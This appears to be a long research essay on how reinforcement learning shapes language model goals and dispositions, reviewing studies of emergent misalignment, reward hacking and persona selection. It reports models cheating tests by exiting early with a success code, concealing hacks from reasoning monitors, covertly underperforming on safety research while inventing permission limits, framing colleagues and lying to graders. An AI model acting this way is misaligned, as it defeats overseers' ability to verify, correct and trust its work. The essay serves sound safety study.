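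Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four invented systems of calculation, such as adding the positions of three code wheels. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

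The base model may have been able to solve some of these problems, but only rarely. A problem with a pass rate of 0.24% has only a 27% chance of being solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training also made some models, especially Llama and Gemma, worse at some operations they had already mastered.

### Problems the base model almost never solved

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen before RL. They first taught it to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

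On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the RL model solved many of the problems within 16. It did so by combining rules into shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. None of these shortcuts had appeared as a single step in the original training data. The model first got better at the basic rules, and the shortcuts became common thousands of updates later.

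Training only on the model's successful attempts gave faster progress at first but then levelled off. An attempt can reach the right answer despite containing an invalid rewrite, and imitating the attempt reinforces that rewrite along with the useful steps. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages rewrites that are more common in the failures.

The original training mattered too. Networks that had seen the reducing rules applied several times in a row later discovered shortcuts through RL, while those that had seen the rules equally often, but with fewer in a row, did much worse. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model supplies the components and RL combines them into procedures.

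They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which they first taught to simplify logical circuits one step at a time. On four levels of problems too long for that approach, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts. The researchers also looked for one kind of shortcut that the training problems had never required on nine test circuits, and the model used it correctly on seven.

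This is good evidence that RL can create procedures the base model hardly ever uses. But the token limit made the problems hard, and the base model might have solved some of them with more tokens. RL taught the model shortcuts, which is a narrower achievement than solving problems it previously had no method for.

A model that never succeeds at a task usually needs extra help to learn it. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to program an imaginary factory in a language they had invented. On one family of puzzles, it failed in all 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, so the model had something to improve before it had written a complete solution. Later they went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The model still failed almost every time for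 about 450 steps, then improved suddenly and eventually solved the whole family.

A few examples from a teacher can help in the same way. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues tested five models on competition and MATH problems. Ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. Their alternative used three rounds of SFT followed by RL, with the SFT drawing on a teacher's solutions to a total of 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that teacher-guided training on only 128 problems the model couldn't solve improved pass@k on AIME problems at every k up to 256. In both cases, some of the new ability may have come from the teacher, and RL may have made it more reliable.

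### Improvement from random rewards

RL can also improve a model's score when the reward carries no information about the task. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics even when its rewards were random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, the gain on 500 MATH problems was 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something else in the updates or in the model.

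In a plain policy gradient, random rewards raise and lower each output's probability equally on average, so the model should only drift at random. GRPO's clipping can break this balance. If clipping stops a token's probability from changing by more than 20% per batch, it can block a decrease for a token with a probability of 0.9 but never an increase, because a 20% increase would take the probability above 1. Random rewards would then tend to make likely tokens more likely. In the original explanation, this strengthened Qwen's habit of reasoning through problems by writing code, which happened to help it with mathematics.

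The result extended only partly to other models and tests. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. Another possible explanation for the gain is that Qwen had already seen the older test problems. When given the first 60% of each of the 500 MATH problems, Qwen reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test whose problems Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of working them out.

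Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything, and that random rewards improve some models outside the Qwen family too. Those results suggest that the deciding factor is the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the main effect of clipping to a change in the model's entropy. It also notes that the original experiment left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can substantially change the model's score before training. Some of the apparent gain could therefore have been recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

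The prompt also matters when there is no problem to solve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. In another test, two versions of the model trained on the same outputs with the same random rewards, but one changed more than the other. The paper suggests that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

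## Can a few bits of reward change behaviour broadly?

A small amount of information can change a model greatly if it selects among things the model can already do. Suppose a model can express any of a million dispositions, or tendencies that appear across many situations, such as flattering users or giving reckless advice. If all are equally likely at first, picking out one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, bits. Twenty pass-or-fail episodes could supply that much if each had an even chance of passing and its result ruled out half of the remaining dispositions.

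Selecting a disposition that accounts for 1% of the base model's behaviour takes only 6.6 bits. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter holds 208 bits, which could record ten separate choices, each from a million options.

Actual RL needs far more episodes, because nobody designs the prompts to split the candidates evenly and much of each update is noise. But the number of bits needed to pick out a disposition doesn't limit how much of the model's behaviour depends on that disposition.

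### How a narrow reward can select a broad disposition

A hypothetical model answers as a careful character 99% of the time and as a careless one 1% of the time. A developer rewards bad medical advice, which the careless character gives in 90% of its answers and the careful one in 5%. At first, about 6% of answers earn the reward, and 15% of those come from the careless character.

Suppose each round of training makes the careless character as common in the model's answers as it was among the rewarded ones. Its share then rises from 1% to 15% after the first round, 77% after the second and 98% after the third. If this character also gives bad financial advice, the model will now do so too, even though it was never rewarded for answers about finance.

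The model could have learned a narrower change, keeping its careful character and giving bad advice only about medicine. Both changes earn the same reward on medical prompts, so the reward carries no information about which one the developer wants. Which one the model learns depends on what the base model already associates with bad medical advice, and on which change is easier to reach through gradient updates.

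### What a small divergence leaves open

A small KL divergence on the training prompts doesn't rule out a broad change in behaviour either, because, as with forgetting, it doesn't limit how much the policy changes on unrelated prompts. A policy trained on mathematics problems could have zero divergence from the base model on those problems and still insult the user on every other prompt.

A guarantee requires overlap between the two sets of prompts. If no prompt is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, then

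average KL in use ≤ C × average KL in training

This guarantee holds because KL divergence is never negative, so making a prompt at most C times as common multiplies its contribution by at most C. If users send even one prompt that training left out, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. Neural networks don't change arbitrarily on unseen prompts, because they use the same weights for every prompt, but those shared weights also let a change learned on one topic spread to another.

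An average can hide a change in rare behaviour, even on the training prompts. If a model goes from doing something harmful in one answer in a million to one in a thousand, this adds less than 0.01 bits to KL(π‖π₀).

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that good behaviour on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. They used SFT to train GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code, meaning programs with security holes that the model supplies without warning. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to a standard set of open-ended questions were misaligned, for example by recommending crimes or endorsing extreme views. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked the model to format its answers as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without the formatting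 request and 43.3% with it.

### Emergent misalignment from supervised training

Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, that model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

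Training a very small adapter can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) did so with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Across the Turner group's experiments, models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, though the 40% rate may come from a larger adapter.

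*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses the same kind of setup to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter for one of the largest matrices in that model's blocks has about 19,000 parameters. The setup multiplies the adapter's output by 256, so the change can still be large.

*An Emergent Mirage* questions how robust emergent misalignment is, partly because the lengths of the training answers affected its results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that the length problem lies in the safe answers used to realign the models. Matching the lengths removes an apparent immunity to further bad training, but the original misalignment remains. The reply also cites evidence that separately trained misaligned models change in nearly the same internal direction, as one would expect if training selects a disposition the model already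 has.

A model can learn the narrow skill without becoming broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) checked models throughout SFT in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and found that broad misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept an average of 93% of the task performance. But with medical training data, which is closer in meaning to the harmful behaviour, early stopping prevented a spread to untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

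### Rewarding bad answers

All of those models learned from written examples, which contain far more information than a reward. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a reward alone could produce the same effect. They used RL to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a version of it without safety training. The prompts asked for code or for advice on health, law or car maintenance. In some runs a grader model rewarded inaccurate answers, while in the control runs it rewarded accurate ones.

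The researchers then asked 44 unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Rewarding bad answers caused significant misalignment in many of the domains, and misalignment increased as training went on. Later checkpoints were also less coherent, so the team reported results from the last checkpoint with fewer than 5% incoherent answers.

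Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the RL models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona, which supports this. They found more direct evidence in GPT-4o models trained with SFT. Wang and colleagues split these models' internal activations into features and found one that, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

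The effect was also easy to reverse. After SFT on insecure code, 35 updates on secure code, with four examples each, reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%, and 35 updates on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This is what one would expect if broad misalignment takes little information to select, since selecting the old behaviour again should also take little. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models that looked repaired on standard questions could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original training data.

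### Learning to cheat

Developers seldom reward bad advice on purpose. They are more likely to accidentally reward a model for cheating, such as by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Earning a reward in an unintended way is called reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

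Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the Anthropic team's design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The team first told a model about several hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented articles about them. One hack was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run. The team then trained the model with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments where the hacks worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly on unrelated tests.

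Two of the remedies show how much context matters. The first, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model still earned rewards by cheating, so the difference must come from what the cheating meant in context. Cheating may teach a model to be untrustworthy when it goes against instructions, but not when the model is doing as it was told.

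The second remedy, further RL from human feedback on chat-like prompts, removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The training had apparently corrected the model's behaviour mainly on prompts like those it used.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models and found a weaker, less consistent effect. Their overall score averages several tests, and one test gives the model an opportunity to frame a colleague. These are some of the most misaligned runs, all without a KL penalty:

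| Model | Source of knowledge about hacks | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | invented documents | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | invented documents | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |

RL didn't cause all of this. Training on the documents alone made Olmo 32B more misaligned before any RL. The 7B model drifted towards misalignment even in a control run where the hacks didn't work, so its high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Inoculation prompting didn't clearly help, and two of the tests showed the most misalignment under inoculation prompts.

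A KL penalty had little effect on the 7B model's overall score, which was 4.0% without it and 4.3% with it. In the 32B model, misalignment was lower with the penalty, but the reasoning was also less honest. The model would work through the programming problem in its written reasoning and then submit a hack. There were too few runs to be confident that the penalty caused this, but the behaviour shows how a model can stay close to its usual way of writing while its actions change.

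OpenAI's own test of reward hacking also had a mixed result. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. None of its answers to their 44 questions were misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training a model to cheat can therefore change related behaviour without making the model generally malicious. Published studies may also exaggerate how often such training causes broad misalignment, because failed attempts to produce it make less interesting papers.

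### Evidence from commercial developers

In 2026 Google and OpenAI each reported an unintended change in behaviour during RL. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run wasn't part of any production model. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

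In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. A model can avoid such a penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it, and here training favoured the second. The results come from the training tasks, so they don't show that the concealment spread to other situations.

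In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI tested a production model, GPT-6 Astra, on pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but their names, comments and documentation made one look like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra often did less without telling the user. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap between the two versions.

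The gap grew from nearly zero to six points during RL, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI also found that one of the RL graders scored covert underperformance well compared with open refusal or full completion. Reward is therefore a plausible cause, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was responsible.

SFT may have contributed too. One SFT dataset made models more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work on safety grounds. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from the finished model, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone could explain it. SFT might have introduced a tendency that RL then strengthened, in which case the behaviour couldn't simply be attributed to one method.

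The behaviour looks more like excessive caution than a plan to obstruct research. When OpenAI excluded every attempt in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical concern, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no sign in the reasoning that Astra was underperforming strategically, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear there.

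By contrast, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like versions given only SFT after pretraining. The tests covered harmful answers, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating. The production models had also been through RL and other training, so RL on a commercial scale needn't change these dispositions much. Google DeepMind cautions that the result may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini.

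### Does on-policy training limit the spread?

These findings are consistent with the evidence that RL preserves old abilities and safety scores. Most of that evidence comes from rewards for correct answers, which do little to reinforce malicious behaviour. A model can also keep its abilities but use them differently. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' SFT experiments, a fifth of the training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes. After this training, GPT-4o lost no accuracy on a test of truthfulness and gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

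A model might still be less likely to pick up a broad disposition when it learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. They then put the same prompt before unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned answers after training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B didn't.

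Distillation gave the opposite result. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) first made a teacher misaligned by training it on a narrow set of harmful answers. The student began as a copy of the original, well-behaved model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. In the SFT version, the student imitated the teacher's answers after a filter removed the misaligned ones. In the on-policy version, the student wrote the answers and the teacher scored each token. The researchers used the same number of updates for both methods and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

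| Llama 3.1 8B | Misaligned answers after training on varied prompts | Misaligned answers after training on MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' average was 83.3%. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, removing misaligned answers from the student's own samples before each update made no difference. The teacher's scores on harmless text were enough to pass on the disposition, so on-policy sampling offers little protection when the feedback favours a bad disposition. However, these scores gave the student far denser feedback than a reward would.

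No published study appears to directly compare how far an unwanted disposition spreads under sparse-reward RL and under SFT when both reach the same performance on the training task. Golechha and colleagues provide the closest comparison within a single model. SFT on insecure code raised Olmo 32B's overall misalignment score by about four points, and the runs that learned reward hacking through RL ended with scores of around 6%. However, the tasks were different, and the SFT figure is an increase while the RL figures are totals.

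Wang and colleagues used different models for the two methods, so their rates aren't comparable either. They found that GPT-4o became about as misaligned under SFT whether or not it had safety training, but o3-mini became substantially more misaligned under RL if it had no safety training. They suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training, as one would expect if reward reinforces only what the model samples.

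## What does the limit imply about where a model's goals come from?

If each episode says so little about the reward, RL may be unable to give a model a goal that it didn't already have in some form. A goal here means an outcome that a model chooses its actions to bring about, across many situations. The argument has three steps:

1. Reward supplies few bits.
2. A goal built from nothing needs many bits.
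3. RL therefore mostly selects and strengthens goals that pretraining made available.

The argument looks weaker once we put numbers on "few" and "many". Its conclusion may still be largely right, but for other reasons.

### How much text fits into 5.3 million bits?

The rewards in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 2 bits per parameter, pretraining could store 250 gigabytes in a model with a trillion parameters, more than 370,000 times as much.

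The limit of 660 kilobytes is large compared with a description of a goal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on where an AI assistant's character comes from, has about 81,000 characters. At one byte per character, 660 kilobytes could hold eight statements of values that long. A model that already knows English would need even less information to encode each one. The essay is roughly 20,000 tokens, so at about 1 bit per token it would take 20,000 bits, or 0.4% of the limit.

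Actual runs probably retain far less information than the limit allows. But even if only one bit in a thousand had a lasting effect on R1-Zero's goals, that would be 5,300 bits, enough for about 100 words of plain text. The limit therefore leaves room for training to give a model a goal, even though it rules out adding much knowledge.

Reward can't specify sentences, so text is only a unit of measurement in this calculation. Training has to build a goal from behaviour that the model samples, through weight changes that gradient updates can produce. The calculation removes one reason to think that RL can't create goals, but it doesn't show that RL does create them.

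### How many bits does a goal need?

Where a model's goals come from depends on what the model can already represent. A network with random weights would have to learn what rubbish and bins are before it could aim to put rubbish in a bin. A language model already has both concepts, so training only has to connect them to its choice of actions.

A commenter on AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's writing about how much RL contributes to language models similarly argues that an entire RL training program fits into about 500 lines of Python, so a goal or a general way of reasoning may also be short to write down. The comparison is a little generous because those 500 lines call on large software libraries, but a goal in a pretrained model can similarly draw on concepts the model has already learned.

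The second premise is therefore plausible for a goal made of concepts the model lacks, but doubtful for a new goal made of familiar ones. For example, perhaps nobody in the pretraining text wanted to pass as many tests as possible in under 100 lines of code, but every part of that goal is familiar. It is hard to say whether RL would select or create such a goal.

Marks and colleagues describe a way for training to add a goal with an even smaller change to the model. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The model can already imitate many characters, and training might add a simple mechanism that switches between them until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters wanted it.

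RL can also produce goal-directed behaviour without pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. These networks are a poor test of the one-bit limit, though, because they also learned from a search through possible moves, which gives much more information than a win or a loss.

### Goals that earn the same reward

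A training run may have enough capacity to store a goal without ensuring that it is the one the developer intended. Suppose a model learns to program from a reward for passing tests. One version tries to complete the task, while another tries to obtain the reward. If the tests accept only working programs, both versions submit the same programs and earn the same rewards.

Such episodes contain no information about which goal the model has, however many there are. Which goal the model ends up with depends on how common each possible goal was in the base model, which one the model happened to try first, and how easily gradient updates can strengthen each one.

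The best policy under a KL penalty keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original proportions. If the version whose goal is to complete the task starts out 99 times as common as the other, it stays 99 times as common. An ordinary policy gradient would tend to increase that ratio.

Exact ties are easily broken, however. Suppose 1% of the tasks have faulty tests, which a program can pass only if the model wrote it to satisfy the tests. Both versions pass 80% of the sound tasks. The reward-seeking version also passes every faulty one, while the other version passes none, so their overall pass rates are 80.2% and 79.2%.

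If each round of training sets a version's share of the model's behaviour to its share of the rewarded programs, the odds of the reward-seeking version rise by about 1.3% per round. If that version starts at 1% of the behaviour, it will be in the majority after 367 rounds. A real network changes gradually and doesn't contain two separate versions, but the example shows how a small flaw in the scorer can greatly change the model over a long run.

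Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found evidence of both effects in the opinions models express. They put 550 questions on 11 topics to Llama and Qwen models throughout training, and classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. SFT changed the answers quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of its answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, and was close to that level after 9% of the training steps.

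RL from human preferences changed the answers less. With PPO and a standard preference dataset, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets express almost the same values, so the reward barely distinguishes between values. When they built a dataset whose preferred and rejected answers clearly differed in values, preference training did change the model's answers, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

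The PPO objective includes a KL penalty, which may also have limited the changes. The opinions that survived RL had come largely from SFT, so we can't assume that what the model had before RL came from pretraining alone.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that RL doesn't generally produce reward optimisers, which it defines as agents that reliably choose reward over completing the task when they can have only one. Turner's reason is that reward is a signal that changes an agent, and the agent need not value it or even represent it.

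In Turner's example, a robot learns to tidy up. A person presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as a tendency to pick up rubbish it sees. By the time the robot works out what the button does, training has given it an interest in tidying but none in the button, so it has no particular reason to press it. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and make the robot less interested in tidying.

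Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people treat that as their aim in life.

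Turner later narrowed the essay in two notes. In November 2022, he withdrew the claim that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In 2023, he limited the argument to policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

The most substantial objection in the replies is that rewards are imperfect, so an agent that understands its situation well will tend to get more reward by choosing the action it expects to be rewarded most than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour reward-seeking over time. The agent would settle on trying to complete the task only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which the commenter calls an extremely strong condition. For example, a model that learns from human ratings can almost always do a little better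 by predicting what the rater will like.

Byrnes replied that training needn't select the higher-scoring policy, because regularisation and other details of the algorithm can favour one that earns slightly less reward. An agent that already cares about the task might also avoid situations that reward something else, much as a person might avoid an addictive drug. Byrnes would still soften the claim that an agent won't try to maximise reward, saying only that it won't necessarily do so.

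Others questioned the analogy with people, since much of the human brain may not work by RL. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* thought Turner's central point was already in that earlier paper, which describes how a trained model's goal can differ from its training objective. Olli Järviniemi, who had praised Turner's essay in a review, later added that reward-seeking is compatible with the essay's argument and likely in some form. Järviniemi's example was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes hacked the tests for its code.

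Turner seems right that reward doesn't become a goal by definition, but the critics also seem right that an imperfect scorer gives reward-seeking a steady advantage. Whether that advantage matters depends on how often the model thinks about reward at the start of training. The tidying robot never did, but a language model was trained on text about graders, test suites and RL, so it can think about reward from the first episode. Turner's essay acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial conditions, but doesn't analyse that case.

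### Do language models run mostly on imitation?

Byrnes argues that the abilities of language models still come mainly from imitating text, in pretraining and SFT, and much less from RL. He estimates that even if RL took up half of the computation used in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. In an invented example, imitation raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and RL then raises it to 90%. The first step supplies 322 bits of information, and the second supplies about 10.

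This count measures how unlikely a success was beforehand, which differs from the information in a reward. It also treats all bits as equally important, which several commenters object to. A fact about what a particular bakery sells can take as many bits as a fact about what the model is trying to do, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe. Perhaps pretraining supplies nearly all the facts and RL supplies the few bits that set the goals.

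Byrnes agrees about the bakery but not about the division of labour, because imitation also teaches goals. A pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. This only predicts text, but once the model can use tools, the same kind of prediction can lead it to act.

Byrnes thinks that abilities learned by imitation come with roughly human tendencies, good and bad, while abilities learned through RL come with a ruthless pursuit of the score. More RL should therefore dilute whatever decency a model picked up from human text. Byrnes takes it as a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RL already causes misbehaviour of this kind. A commenter pointed out that nobody has a bound on how fast the dilution happens, and Byrnes conceded that the rate can't be worked out from first principles, although there is now some evidence from real models.

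Byrnes also argues that RL can't have completely transformed these models, because the reasoning they write before answering is still mostly readable, even though RL on final answers does little to keep it that way. One reply is that RL can change how a model weighs its options between one token and the next while its reasoning stays readable. This is compatible with Byrnes's claim, which rules out only a complete transformation, but a partial one could be enough to change a model's goals.

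### Characters learned in pretraining

Marks and colleagues offer a more specific account of where goals come from, called the persona selection model. To predict stories, speeches and arguments, a model has to learn what many kinds of people and characters want. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way, and goals come as part of the character. This fits emergent misalignment well, since someone who slips security holes into a program is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

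They expect training to reuse characters the model can already simulate, because that is the simplest way to fit the data. If a model can already simulate people pursuing goals, training only has to adjust it to play a helpful person, whereas it would have to build a new source of goal-directed behaviour separately.

Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues concerns goals that reward is unlikely to have taught. They gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. The result shows that a model can get a ready-made goal from pretraining, but not that this model pursues paperclips, since it was completing a leading sentence.

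They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) that changed the pretraining data. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the assistant behave worse after post-training, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This is stronger evidence because the researchers varied the supposed cause directly.

Other observations fit less well. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued an unfinished user message that offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a simple probability question, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

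The Assistant wasn't speaking, so post-training had affected more than the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether a model has goals separate from its characters. But the preference, at least in this form, was absent before post-training, and anyone who attributes it to selection alone has to explain how it came to influence text written in someone else's voice.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a short post, suggests that persona selection describes light RL but not heavy RL. Its evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful under strong pressure from reward, which choosing a more helpful character wouldn't explain. The post doesn't establish how much RL it would take for the description to stop fitting. The odd reasoning also doesn't show that the model's goal is odd, since the model could be using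 a strange shorthand to pursue an ordinary one.

### Values inherited by the scorer

The argument from bits assumes that reward comes from outside the model. But in RL from human preferences, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which is itself a language model fine-tuned to predict which answers people prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that these reward models have value biases from their own pretraining.

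They ask a question that calls for a one-word answer and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary. An earlier study had asked two reward models what the greatest thing ever is. The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

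Christian and colleagues extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the prompt. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma group included five about relationships and none about achievement. For the Llama group, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

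Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying models, both before and after instruction tuning. They also compared 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. In every pair, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. To rule out differences in training, they built their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. They call the inherited bias "surprisingly durable" in their ICLR 2026 abstract.

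Pretraining can therefore influence a policy's values twice, once through the model that is learning and once through the model that scores it. Some of the bits in the reward reflect the scorer's biases rather than what the human raters wanted, so even a reward with plenty of information may partly pass on what the scorer learned in pretraining. This doesn't apply when a program checks the answer, and a preference for one word over another is very different from a goal.

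### What survives RL

On-policy RL tends to preserve behavior that its reward doesn't measure. This helps when the base model has good dispositions, and RL on mathematics seems to leave refusals of harmful requests in place. But bad dispositions should also survive, so a base model that has learned to flatter its users should keep doing so when it is rewarded only for correct algebra.

RL is especially unlikely to remove a bad disposition that appears only in situations that training leaves out. The reward can't penalise behaviour that the model never samples during training, and more episodes of the same kind don't help. Such a disposition might still disappear by accident, but a developer couldn't count on that. This is one reason to consider values as well as performance when choosing a base model, as Christian and colleagues recommend.

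When the scorer makes mistakes, training is more likely to remove good dispositions than bad ones. Suppose a grader sometimes accepts a false claim that a program works. A model then earns more reward by lying about a failure than by admitting it, so training makes it lie more often. If honest reports lower the pass rate from 80.2% to 79.2%, then by the same calculation as in the programming example, a model that starts out honest 99% of the time is mostly dishonest after 367 rounds.

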